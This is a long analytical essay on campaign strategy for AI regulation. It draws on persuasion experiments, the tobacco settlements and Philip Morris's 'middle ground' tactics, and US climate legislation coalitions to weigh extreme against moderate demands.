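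People are slightly more likely, on average, to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) combined 89 comparisons of what people agreed to do and 53 of what they actually did. The technique had a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing and 0.08 with doing. If about half of all participants agree, a correlation of 0.14 means that roughly 57 percent agree after refusing a larger request and 43 percent agree without one. If about half do what was asked, a correlation of 0.08 means about 54 percent do it after refusing a larger request and 46 percent without one.

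An older meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that the technique works only for prosocial causes and only if the second request follows soon after the first. A lobbyist could meet both conditions by asking an aide for a pause and then, in the same meeting, settling for outside audits. A movement that demands a ban one year and audits three years later would fail the timing condition.

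The technique may also fail when the two requests come from different organizations. If PauseAI asked for a halt and a think tank then asked for audits, the think tank would have conceded nothing, so the aide would have no concession to return. In the field experiment reported in *To comply or not comply* (1975), researchers asked 32 people to answer 50 questions by telephone, expecting them to refuse. A different public service organization later asked them to answer 30, and 22 percent agreed, compared with 33 percent of people who had received no earlier request. With so few participants, that gap may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

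The same experiment also supports the opposite approach of starting with a small request. Among people who had first answered eight questions, 52 percent agreed to answer the 30. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door* technique, and it resembles Levin's ratchet. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* puts its average effect at 0.17, compared with 0.15 for door-in-the-face, and found that the foot-in-the-door effect didn't depend on a short delay between requests. Both figures are small, and a ratchet in government relies on offices and legal powers that have no equivalent in a telephone survey. Still, these experiments give a campaigner no reason to prefer starting high to starting low.

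### Making a policy look centrist

The political scientist Gabor Simonovits came closest to testing the Overton window claim, in six survey experiments published in 2017. Participants considered mainstream liberal and conservative policies on an issue, and some also saw a more extreme policy on one side. The extreme policy made the mainstream one on the same side look more centrist, and support for the mainstream policy rose. Simonovits found no sign that participants' own views on the issue had changed.

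Support for a policy can rise while opinions stay the same. Suppose a voter's ideal is 4 on the scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a pause). She places voluntary audits at 2 and mandatory tests at 7, so she prefers the audits. Then she hears about a permanent worldwide ban. Mandatory tests now seem less drastic, and she moves them to 5.5. Her ideal is still 4, but the tests are now 1.5 points from it and the audits are 2 points away, so she switches to the tests.

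This works only on people whose views lie between the alternatives, so Simonovits wouldn't expect any effect in a group made up entirely of strong liberals or strong conservatives. The effect also varied in size between samples. The online workers in some samples were unusually liberal and may also have read the questions more carefully, and he couldn't tell which explained the difference.

Either side can use the tactic. If campaigners' talk of a ban makes mandatory tests look moderate, a proposal to forbid all AI regulation should do the same for voluntary audits, and the two effects could cancel out.

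None of this shows that the extreme proposal itself becomes more acceptable. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied a process that could make it so. They offered Americans money to support an anti-immigration cause, and fewer people accepted if they expected the surveyor to see their choice. The gap between public and private choices disappeared when people came to think that Donald Trump was more popular. They had learned that others agreed with them, and they didn't need to see a more extreme view for contrast. ControlAI's growing list of lawmakers could work the same way, because a lawmaker who sees the names on it can expect not to be alone.

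### From a survey to a vote

Simonson, Cialdini and Simonovits all studied people who had little at stake. A legislator voting on a final bill compares it with the status quo, and people on both sides have told her what the bill would do. If an extreme proposal doesn't change which policy she wants, it can change her vote only by changing where she thinks the bill falls on the policy spectrum. It would be hard to mislead a veteran of tax policy in that way, but it may be easier to mislead an aide who has half an hour to spend on AI.

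The effect could also reach politicians through voters. If voters see mandatory tests as centrist, a politician can support the tests with less risk, even if she doesn't see them as centrist herself. This is closer to what Overton meant by the window, but it takes several steps, and a small effect in a survey may fade at each one.

The public needs little persuading to support AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 78 percent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 8 percent preferred no regulation. The question didn't mention a ban, and adding an extreme proposal like that could have won over no more than the other 22 percent, most of whom were unsure.

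The poll offered two options at a time, so it can't reveal a compromise effect. A pollster could test for one by adapting Simonson's apartment experiment. Half the sample would choose between standards and no regulation. The other half would make the same choice after reading about a ban that has no chance of passing. If reading about the ban makes standards more appealing, a larger share of the second half should choose them.

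The poll does show how a moderate option can draw people away from an extreme one. Asked to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, only 38 percent did. This may not prove that a moderate offer weakens demand for something stronger, though Soares and Alfour might see it that way. Many of the people who switched had probably never wanted a ban much and chose it only because the alternative was no rules at all. The guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining, which may have attracted people who care little about AI safety.

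### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

Extreme warnings could also hurt other causes by taking attention from them. Some campaigners against AI's present-day harms say talk of extinction does this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

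Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that all three sets would have the same tone.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment fits Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion least well, because the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious the present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the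 number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

In every group in that last experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones, so the fear that talk of extinction will make the public forget about bias and misinformation looks exaggerated. But the critics are also concerned about how governments and funders spend their time and money, and legislatures have more trouble acting on two problems at once than people have worrying about them. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, so their results don't show whether attention to extinction takes time and money away from present harms.

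Worry also doesn't always lead to action. Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, that compared how much different AI harms moved people to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. A campaigner who wants signatures on a petition for ordinary AI rules may therefore do better with a different subject, even if talking about extinction does no damage.

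### The TIME article

Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter. He thought the letter's six-month pause was far too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Readers who had thought the pause letter extreme could now compare it with a much more extreme proposal.

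Levin had heard people in Washington cite the article both for and against milder ideas, and he thought it had done more harm than good. But the advocate who had asked policymakers what annoyed them about meetings counted it among several interventions that had helped, including the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Levin wasn't sure even the pause letter had helped.

They could both be right, about different listeners. Their evidence also probably misses some of the effect. Someone who dismisses safety advocates because of the airstrikes knows the reason and can say so, but someone who finds safety tests more reasonable by contrast may not realize that the article influenced them. Conversations in Washington will therefore tend to reveal the harm more often than the benefit.

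Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* objects to backing unsound ideas as a tactic, but accepts that people should argue for unpopular ideas they believe in. This objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, because he meant what he wrote and was not making an opening bid.

An experiment could separate contrast from guilt by association by varying who makes the extreme demand. Congressional aides would each read one of three accounts of a bill requiring safety tests.

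| What the aides read | If only contrast operates | If only association operates |
|---|---|---|
| The bill alone | Baseline | Baseline |
| The bill, and a call for a worldwide halt from someone unconnected with it | Support rises | Little change |
| The bill, and the same call from one of its backers | Support rises | Support falls |

The researchers would also ask how extreme the bill seemed and how much the aides trusted its backers. If both effects occur, aides who see the third version should find the bill milder but trust its backers less, and the vote would depend on which mattered more. A fourth version could add the airstrikes to test whether the damage comes from the halt or from the threat of force.

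Historical records could also help. The best evidence for contrast would be a lawmaker who opposed outside testing before March 2023 and later supported it as the alternative to a shutdown. For association, it would be a lawmaker who withdrew support from a testing bill and cited the article as a reason. Comparing the mood in Congress before and after the article would prove little, because ChatGPT and the pause letter had appeared within the previous four months.

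## Tobacco settlements and regulation written with the industry

In the late 1990s, American anti-smoking groups had to decide whether to bargain with the cigarette companies. Some bargained twice. The first deal failed in the Senate in 1998 and the second became law in 2009, so both are old enough to judge. Meanwhile, the industry ran its own campaigns to claim the middle ground, and lawsuits later forced it to release many of the planning documents.

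### What Matthew Myers negotiated

By 1997 about 40 states were suing tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The industry was also fighting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in court over a 1996 rule that restricted marketing to minors. On April 3 the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met secretly with state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids attended for the public health side. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, defends Myers in his 2001 book, *Smoke in Their Eyes*. In a review of the book, also titled *Smoke in their eyes*, Shatenstein accepts that Myers meant well but faults him for going without telling his allies.

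Under the deal negotiators announced on June 20, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, stop advertising outdoors, retire Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man, and accept FDA regulation of their products. Congress would have to write the deal into law. The full terms, reproduced in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997), also list what the companies wanted in return, mainly protection from lawsuits.

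Smokers could no longer bring class actions, and juries could not award punitive damages for anything the companies had done before the law took effect. The industry would pay no more in judgments each year than a third of its base payment to the government, or about $5 billion once that payment reached $15 billion. A company could also subtract 80 percent of what it paid in judgments from its share of the annual payment, so a $10 million verdict would cost it $2 million.

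The deal also capped the penalties for underage smoking. Daily smoking by minors had to fall 60 percent by the tenth year, and the industry would owe $80 million for each percentage point it fell short. If smoking fell by only 20 percent, the penalty would be $3.2 billion, but the cap reduced it to $2 billion. Companies that could prove they had obeyed the law and tried hard could get back up to 75 percent of that, leaving as little as $500 million to pay.

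The FDA could make companies reduce nicotine but could not eliminate it for at least twelve years. Before ordering either change, it would have to show that the change was technically feasible and would not create significant demand for black-market cigarettes.

### Two kinds of opponent

C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, and David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it wrote the 1996 rule, wanted a national law but a much stronger one. In July 1997 the Advisory Committee on Tobacco Policy and Public Health, which they chaired, asked for no limits on the FDA's power over nicotine, uncapped penalties for underage smoking, and a ban on smoking in every workplace. The committee called its plan "neither incremental nor utopian", so it too claimed a kind of middle. The committee took no position on liability for the past.

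Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, cared most about liability. In Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tobacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), he argued that the deal would have stopped the courts from bringing the industry to justice and overridden many state and local rules. He was only partly right about the rules, because the deal would have kept federal control over labels and advertising but let cities restrict sales and smoking as strictly as they liked. Glantz also complained that Myers's group and two large charities had ignored an October 1996 agreement among public health groups not to make a deal with the industry.

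Protesters outside Myers's office handed out "wanted" posters accusing him of selling out public health, according to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001). Koop refused to speak for ENACT, the coalition of health groups that wanted Congress to approve a settlement, because it "aims so low", California Healthline's *PUBLIC HEALTH* reported. Myers replied that ENACT, like Koop, had endorsed President Clinton's tougher proposals.

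The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Taking Action to Reduce Tobacco Use* (1998) also objected to the black-market test, calling it an unreasonable burden that would "hamstring FDA". By spring the moderates had moved toward their critics. The major health groups had essentially adopted the Koop-Kessler recommendations, according to CancerNetwork's *Health Groups Take United Stand on Tobacco Legislation*.

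### How the McCain bill died

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, sponsored the main bill, which his committee approved 19 to 1. The bill raised the companies' payments from $368 billion to $516 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* reported that the committee dropped the ban on class actions but still limited liability payouts to $6.5 billion a year. The companies turned against the bill anyway and spent $40 million fighting it.

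The bill next lost its limit on payouts. Senators voted 61 to 37 to keep alive an amendment removing it, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. The majority combined liberal Democrats furious with the industry and conservative Republicans who wanted to wreck the bill, according to a newspaper report (Media Awareness Project's *Tobacco Bill Suffers Setback Over Liability-Limit Vote*). Senator Dick Durbin, one of the liberals, thought a harsher bill might bring the companies back to negotiations, where Congress could offer them the limit again (Media Awareness Project's *Anti-Smoking Bill Hits Snag In Senate*), but they never returned.

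Republicans also added a tax cut for married couples and measures against illegal drugs, and some of them then complained about the bill's cost. In June 1998 the bill got 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate and 53 of the 60 needed to waive the budget rules, according to ProPublica's record of the votes.

According to Time's *Up in Smoke*, Senator Mitch McConnell had privately told the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that the industry was promising to run advertisements defending Republican senators against the charge of killing the bill. "We can walk away from this," he said.

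That November the companies settled with the 46 states that had not yet made their own agreements. The Master Settlement Agreement banned many kinds of marketing, especially to the young, and required payments with no end date. Viscusi, in *Smoke-Filled Rooms*, puts the total for all the state settlements at $243 billion, about two-thirds of what the companies had offered in 1997. States spent much of the money on repairing potholes and closing budget gaps. Because the agreement was a contract and not an act of Congress, it could not give the FDA new powers or stop smokers from suing.

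| What critics of the deal demanded | June 1997 deal | McCain bill at its defeat | Master Settlement Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA power over nicotine, without limits | Could reduce it, but not eliminate it for 12 years | Clear FDA authority over tobacco | None | Dropped |
| Uncapped penalties for underage smoking | Capped at $2 billion a year | Tougher than in the committee's bill | None | Dropped |
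| An end to marketing aimed at minors | Broad bans | Strict limits, open to challenge in court | Narrower bans | Weakened |
| No protection from smokers' lawsuits | No class actions or past punitive damages; yearly cap | No protection | No protection | Kept |

### The law that Philip Morris supported

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, so only Congress could grant it. Congress did so in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Both Philip Morris and Myers's group, by then called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, supported the Act. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) traces it to the failed deal of 1997.

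Philip Morris had several reasons to want regulation. It sold the most cigarettes, and rules that made new products harder to launch would help it keep that lead. A 1998 company legal paper, subtitled "Towards a Sensible Regulatory Framework", proposed that adults continue accepting the inherent risks of smoking while the government kept them informed. Glantz and colleagues suspect that the company hoped to shift responsibility for the danger onto the government. According to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), the company also knew from its own market research that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe.

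| Demand | Power gained in 2009 | Limit accepted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of nicotine | FDA may order reductions | Never to zero | FDA proposed a very low limit in January 2025 |
| Ban on flavors | Most flavors banned in cigarettes | Menthol left out, though the FDA may add it | FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022; the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025 |
| Stronger warnings | Large pictures on the front and back of packs | None | A court struck them down in 2012; the FDA issued new ones in 2020 |
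| State and local control | Sales and much marketing | No state standards for the product itself | Massachusetts and California banned menthol sales |

*Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* records that the new warnings were still not on packs at the end of 2022, when the companies won another delay. Glantz and colleagues had predicted years of lawsuits, but over clauses that make the FDA consider technical feasibility and black markets. The companies instead fought the warnings on free-speech grounds. They could have done the same if Glantz had written the whole law, so the compromise probably didn't cause that delay.

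Menthol is a better example of a harmful concession. About 70 percent of the cigarettes African Americans smoked were menthol. Congress could have banned menthol in 2009 along with strawberry and chocolate, but it left the decision to the FDA, so a later administration could stop the ban without asking Congress. The clause that preserved state control over sales worked better, because it let states act where the FDA had not.

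It is unclear whether these concessions were necessary. The House had rejected an earlier version of the bill in 2004. The bill's supporters had settled the basic terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power for years, and they didn't reopen them after Democrats won the 2008 election or after an appeals court upheld a ruling in May 2009 that the companies had broken the racketeering law. They could have used that ruling to demand the removal of the industry's three nonvoting seats on the FDA's tobacco science committee. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, which suggests that supporters could have asked for more. But some of those 79 senators may have voted yes only because the largest cigarette company had no objection.

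### Smoking sections as a compromise

From 1989 Philip Morris promoted a middle position between unrestricted smoking and a complete ban, urging hotels and restaurants to "accommodate" both smokers and nonsmokers with separate sections and better ventilation. *The so-called "Spanish model"* describes how the company took the campaign abroad in the 1990s. An international hotel and restaurant association ran the campaign publicly, while Philip Morris planned, supervised and paid for it. During the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, the campaign persuaded a quarter of the city's restaurants to enlarge their smoking areas, according to *Smoke Rings*.

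Smoke spreads, so dividing a building between smokers and nonsmokers doesn't give each side half of what it wants. *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation* found more nicotine in the nonsmoking rooms of hotels that also had smoking rooms than in the rooms of hotels that banned smoking entirely. It also found more nicotine on the hands of nonsmokers who had spent a night in those nonsmoking rooms.

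The 1997 deal included the same arrangement. It would have confined indoor smoking in most buildings to ventilated areas and exempted bars, casinos and all restaurants except fast-food ones. Several countries later passed similar laws, and *Smokefree Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* notes that the laws in Spain and Chile closely resembled the industry's program.

| Where campaigners wanted smoke-free air | First rule | Later rule | Result |
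|---|---|---|---|
| United States, national law | 1997 deal: ventilated smoking areas, many exemptions | The deal never became law | Dropped |
| Spain | 2005: smoking areas in bars and restaurants | 2010: smoke-free, except for up to 30 percent of hotel rooms | Weakened, then mostly won |
| Chile | 2006: smoking areas in most public places | 2013: smoke-free indoors | Weakened, then mostly won |
| Flights in the United States | 1988: smoke-free on flights of up to two hours | 1989: up to six hours; 2000: all flights to and from the country | Won in stages |

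The resemblance doesn't prove that Philip Morris caused the Spanish or Chilean law, since legislators might have thought of smoking sections on their own. If the company did cause them, it gained only a few years before stricter laws followed, much as Levin's ratchet would predict. Neither the industry nor the campaigners who called the first laws useless had wanted that sequence.

### Project Sunrise

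In 1996 Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, an eleven-year plan to restore its reputation and political influence. TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise* quotes the company's internal documents. In one, a manager named Joshua Slavitt proposed building relationships with "so-called 'moderate' anti-tobacco groups" to disrupt the movement's unity and draw attention to the "prohibitionists". Another document recommended working with groups that supported federal laws on youth smoking, and starting a debate that would set them against people who wanted to ban cigarettes. It also included the instruction to "position antis as extremists". In 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had already recommended "seizing the political center and forcing the anti-smokers to an extreme".

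These papers are unusually direct evidence of what a company intended by middle positioning, but much weaker evidence that it worked. The movement did split within a year or so, over a youth-smoking deal, and PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* treats the later quarrel over FDA regulation as the plan succeeding. But Myers's secrecy explains a good deal of the anger in 1997. Glantz and Myers also disagreed about liability and about whether anything good could come from Washington, and would have done so even if Slavitt had written nothing.

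The effort to isolate extremists may even have backfired. After the Master Settlement Agreement, campaigners read the industry's internal documents, and most people in the international movement came to refuse any contact with the companies, according to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*.

A smaller episode offers better evidence that a company can gain by granting a demand in a form harmless to itself. Activists asked Philip Morris to put health warnings on the cigarettes it sold abroad. The company refused at first but later added them voluntarily. Wander and Malone, whose 2006 study California Healthline summarized, found that this helped the company politically. The warnings didn't deter smoking, and in some countries many smokers couldn't read them.

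### Who sank the 1997 deal, and was it worth saving?

Pertschuk thinks the movement's leaders "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". By his account, Congress could have passed much of the deal if Glantz and his followers had not turned the debate into one about immunity. The strongest evidence for his view is the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000, which ended the FDA's regulation of tobacco until the 2009 Act. Glantz had said two years before the ruling that he didn't expect the FDA to lose, so he was comparing the deal with a status quo in which the agency already regulated tobacco.

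The order of events weakens Pertschuk's case. The companies abandoned the McCain bill before the vote to remove its limit on their liability. They left partly because McCain's committee and people like Koop and Kessler, who wanted a national law, had raised the bill's costs. The bill fell three votes short after an industry advertising campaign and a decision by Republican leaders. Glantz liked the final version, which he said "didn't have anything bad in it", but he admitted that distrust over immunity had kept health groups from uniting behind it in time. The hard-liners therefore share some of the blame for losing a bill they had come to support.

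The 2009 Act improved on the original deal in some ways, with larger warnings, more local control over advertising and no protection from lawsuits for companies. It was worse in others. The deal would have let the FDA start work on eliminating nicotine entirely after about 2010, but the Act permanently forbids that. The Act also has no penalties for companies when too many children smoke.

By rejecting the deal, the movement kept smokers' right to sue but lost about a decade of FDA authority. Writing in 2001, Pertschuk could reasonably consider this a terrible trade. It looks less terrible now, because after the FDA gained the power to limit nicotine, it took until 2025 to propose a limit. If the agency had held the same power in 1998 but had to pass a stricter black-market test, it might not have moved any faster.

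### Winning without a bargain

Smoke-free laws, by contrast, spread locally. By 1997 more than 800 American communities had significantly restricted smoking in workplaces and public places, usually before their state governments did. Glantz thought campaigners did well locally because the industry's spending reached a point of diminishing returns there, and campaigners could usually raise enough resources of their own to win. He argued that the industry's money had more effect on the result in larger jurisdictions.

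The airline law, which Glantz and colleagues call the one clear victory over tobacco in Congress, also started small, covering only short flights. The industry fought it and got nothing in return. Earlier federal laws had been bargains. In 1965 the companies accepted warning labels, and Congress barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, a ban that lasted until 2009. A 1970 compromise took cigarette commercials off television and radio, which meant broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages. Those messages had been reducing smoking more than the commercials increased it.

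Glantz is therefore a hard-liner who believes in small steps. He said that tobacco control had advanced through clear steps, "no matter how small", and had stalled whenever the industry got something in return. He wanted to approach the state lawsuits the same way. Mississippi, the first state to settle, had a clause entitling it to any better terms a later state obtained, so when Florida won the removal of billboards, Mississippi's came down too. Texas then improved on Florida's terms, and Minnesota on Texas's. Levin and Glantz would both call that progress and would disagree only about what a campaign may offer in exchange for each step.

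Local action has limits, though. A town can ban smoking in its own restaurants regardless of what other towns do, but it can't control how much nicotine goes into cigarettes made in another state. Glantz himself said FDA authority over tobacco was the one thing only a national law could secure.

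## Climate coalitions and the movement that followed them

American climate campaigners needed a national law for much the same reason as Glantz did. A state can regulate its own power plants, but only Congress can limit emissions across the whole economy. In 2009 environmental groups and large companies negotiated over a bill to do that, but it did not pass the Senate. In 2022, after a youth movement had spent years demanding much more, Congress passed a different kind of climate law. Three years later it repealed a large part of that law.

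### What the coalition offered

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of companies and environmental groups, launched in January 2007. It wanted *cap and trade*, in which the government sets a limit on total emissions that falls over time, issues a permit for each ton, and lets companies buy and sell the permits. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol recounts in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the idea had already worked once. In 1990, Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund helped George H. W. Bush's White House set up such a market for the pollution that causes acid rain. Emissions fell further, and at a lower cost, than expected.

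By January 2009 the U.S. Climate Action Partnership had 26 corporations and five environmental groups, according to NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009). That month it published its terms in *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009). The members couldn't agree on one target for 2020, so they settled on a range of 14 to 20 percent below 2005 levels, and each could lobby for its preferred figure.

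Companies could meet part of their obligation with *offsets*, which are payments for emission cuts outside the capped industries, such as preserving a forest. The blueprint would have initially limited offsets to 2 billion tons a year. It also suggested giving about 40 percent of the permits' value to local electricity and gas utilities to hold down their customers' bills.

The National Wildlife Federation left the partnership. ThinkProgress' *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* called the blueprint "unilateral disarmament" if Congress treated it as a starting point, because fossil fuel companies would then work to weaken it further. (A later note on the same article said the climate bill had turned out better than its author expected.)

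### What the House conceded

The Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) describes the draft bill that Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey released in March 2009. By May, Waxman had lowered the bill's 2020 target for emissions cuts and agreed to give free permits to industries such as steel and aluminum, according to AGC's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continue Negotiations on Climate Change* (2009). The House passed the bill on June 26.

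| Demand | Early position | House bill, June 2009 | Result in the House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions by 2020 | 20% below 2005 | 17% | Weakened |
| Cut in emissions by 2050 | 83% below 2005 | 83% | Kept |
| Renewable electricity | 25% by 2025, up to a fifth of it from efficiency | 20% by 2020, up to a quarter of it from efficiency | Weakened, but due sooner |
| Companies pay for permits | President Obama wanted to auction them all | About 16% auctioned in 2016 and 65% in 2030 | Weakened |
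| Cleaner motor fuel | 10% lower emissions by 2030 | None | Dropped |

Some of the concessions went to Democrats from coal states. Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Climate Bill Gives Coal a Competitive Future* reported that Rick Boucher of Virginia said his deal with Waxman would preserve coal jobs. But USCAP had proposed the largest group of free permits before those talks. The House bill gave local utilities 39.5 percent of the permits for 2016, almost exactly what USCAP had suggested in January. The environmental groups in USCAP had therefore conceded these permits before Congress began to bargain, as critics of the middle would predict. However, they had conceded them to companies in their own coalition, and those companies might not have backed a bill without them.

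Offsets could have weakened the bill even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) puts American emissions in 2005 at about 7.2 billion tons. The cap would eventually have covered 84.5 percent of them, so a 17 percent cut comes to roughly 1 billion tons a year. The bill allowed 2 billion tons of offsets, so on paper, companies could have met the 2020 target without reducing their own emissions. The bill also had other measures, including money to protect tropical forests, and one estimate put the possible total cut at 28 to 33 percent.

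The bill passed 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. Four switched votes would have defeated it, so at least some of the concessions to coal states were probably necessary.

Campaigners were also offering to give up part of a power the federal government already had. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate them. The House bill would have taken away part of that power, and a Senate bill somewhat less of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009). The EPA kept its power when the legislation died, so the country still had a way to regulate emissions.

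### Why the Senate never voted

In the Senate, the Democrat John Kerry, the Republican Lindsey Graham and the independent Joe Lieberman spent months on a compromise climate bill that would also have expanded nuclear power and offshore drilling. Graham left the talks in April 2010, around the time an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion made the drilling provisions, a concession to win votes, an embarrassment. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill in July, and it never came to a vote, as The Week's *How Washington politics killed the climate bill* recounts.

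Skocpol thinks the campaign relied too much on insiders. A company in USCAP could help write the bill while also belonging to a trade association that fought it. An environmental group couldn't campaign for a stronger bill without breaking the deal, so it kept making concessions on free permits and offsets. The campaign also treated the public as background support. It advertised "green jobs" in general terms, while opponents told families they would pay up to $3,100 more a year for energy. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

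She contrasts this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million building a network across dozens of states. Climate campaigners had far more money but no comparable network. The health care coalition demanded a public insurance plan, which was more than key senators would accept but less than the fully public system that others on the left wanted. When a Republican won a special Senate election in January 2010, many Democrats were ready to give up. The coalition dropped the public plan in the final weeks but kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill.

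Skocpol also thinks the coalition failed to see how far right Republicans were moving. She told WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013) that by 2006 the party had a plan to discourage its politicians from compromising on cap and trade. USCAP expected business support to bring in Republican votes, but even Senator John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, backed away.

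Her two explanations don't fit together perfectly. If Republicans would have refused any climate bill, a mass movement on the left might not have helped. It could have pressured coal-state Democrats, but Skocpol says some of them were always going to vote no, so the bill needed Republican votes. Health reform passed the Senate without any, with the support of 58 Democrats and two independents, so comparing the two bills may overstate how much organizing mattered.

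Many environmentalists preferred to blame the recession or the White House for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol answers that health reform passed during the same recession, and so did the climate bill in the House. Ryan Lizza reported in the New Yorker, in an article reprinted in Democracy Astray's *As the World Burns* (2011), that Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, wouldn't spend much effort on a bill without sixty Senate votes. But supporters of health reform complained about Obama in almost the same words, and their bill still passed.

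Others blame the Senate itself, where a bill needs sixty votes to overcome a filibuster. Grist's *Lessons from climate fight* (2010) argued that the failure revealed a dysfunctional Senate, not an incompetent green movement. Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010) thought only a miracle could have got the bill through. Yet private counts gave it forty votes at best, according to NYPAN's *For the Third Time in Three Decades, Congress Punts*, so it might have failed under majority rule too. (Senators have little reason to promise votes to a doomed bill, and forty may understate its support.)

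Grist's later reply, *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agrees with her about the Republicans but points out that much of Washington also missed the change. That is a fair defense of the environmental groups' judgment, but not of their strategy, which depended on Republican votes.

### Bill McKibben and the news

From 2012, the writer Bill McKibben and his organization, 350.org, urged universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Selling shares hardly hurts a company directly, since somebody else buys them. The campaign aimed to make owning the shares disreputable.

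In a 2019 paper, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman of the University of Michigan tested whether divestment had changed the wider debate. They used software to analyze about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. Their method, network text analysis, maps which issues and people appear together, so it can show an idea moving from the edge of a debate toward the center.

Divestment made limited progress, but as it entered the debate, previously marginal ideas received more attention. These included a carbon tax and "stranded assets", the fossil fuel reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment*, published in The Conversation, concludes that a campaign with a largely unattainable goal can still create openings for moderates. More radical movements, such as those that blamed capitalism, had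 less influence on the debate, according to a version of the article on Resilience.

This gives radical agendas more credit than the experiments of Simpson and colleagues did, perhaps because those experiments measured support for moderate groups, not attention to policies. But the articles can't separate McKibben's influence from that of other events in those years, including the approach of the 2015 Paris climate summit. The starting date may also exaggerate the change. Hoffman says in University of Michigan News' *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists had been writing about cap and trade before. Many did in 2009, however, so some of the later rise may have been coverage recovering from a drop after the Senate's failure.

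Moderates also influenced radicals. McKibben based his argument on figures for unburnable fuel reserves from Carbon Tracker, a moderate financial think tank.

None of this attention produced a federal carbon tax. Even in Washington State, which reliably elects Democrats, voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018.

### A tax with excellent endorsements

In February 2017 the Climate Leadership Council, whose best-known members were the former Republican cabinet secretaries James Baker and George Shultz, proposed a moderate version of the carbon tax. The tax would start at $40 a ton, and the government would return all the money in equal payments called *carbon dividends*, initially about $2,000 a year for a family of four. In exchange, Congress would repeal much of the existing climate regulation. The first version also protected companies from lawsuits over past emissions,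 much like the tobacco deal of 1997, but the council later dropped that protection.

ExxonMobil, BP and Shell backed the plan, and so did several environmental groups. In January 2019 the council published a statement in favor of a carbon tax with dividends. Its signers included 27 Nobel laureates in economics and all four living former heads of the Federal Reserve. Neither house of Congress ever voted on the plan.

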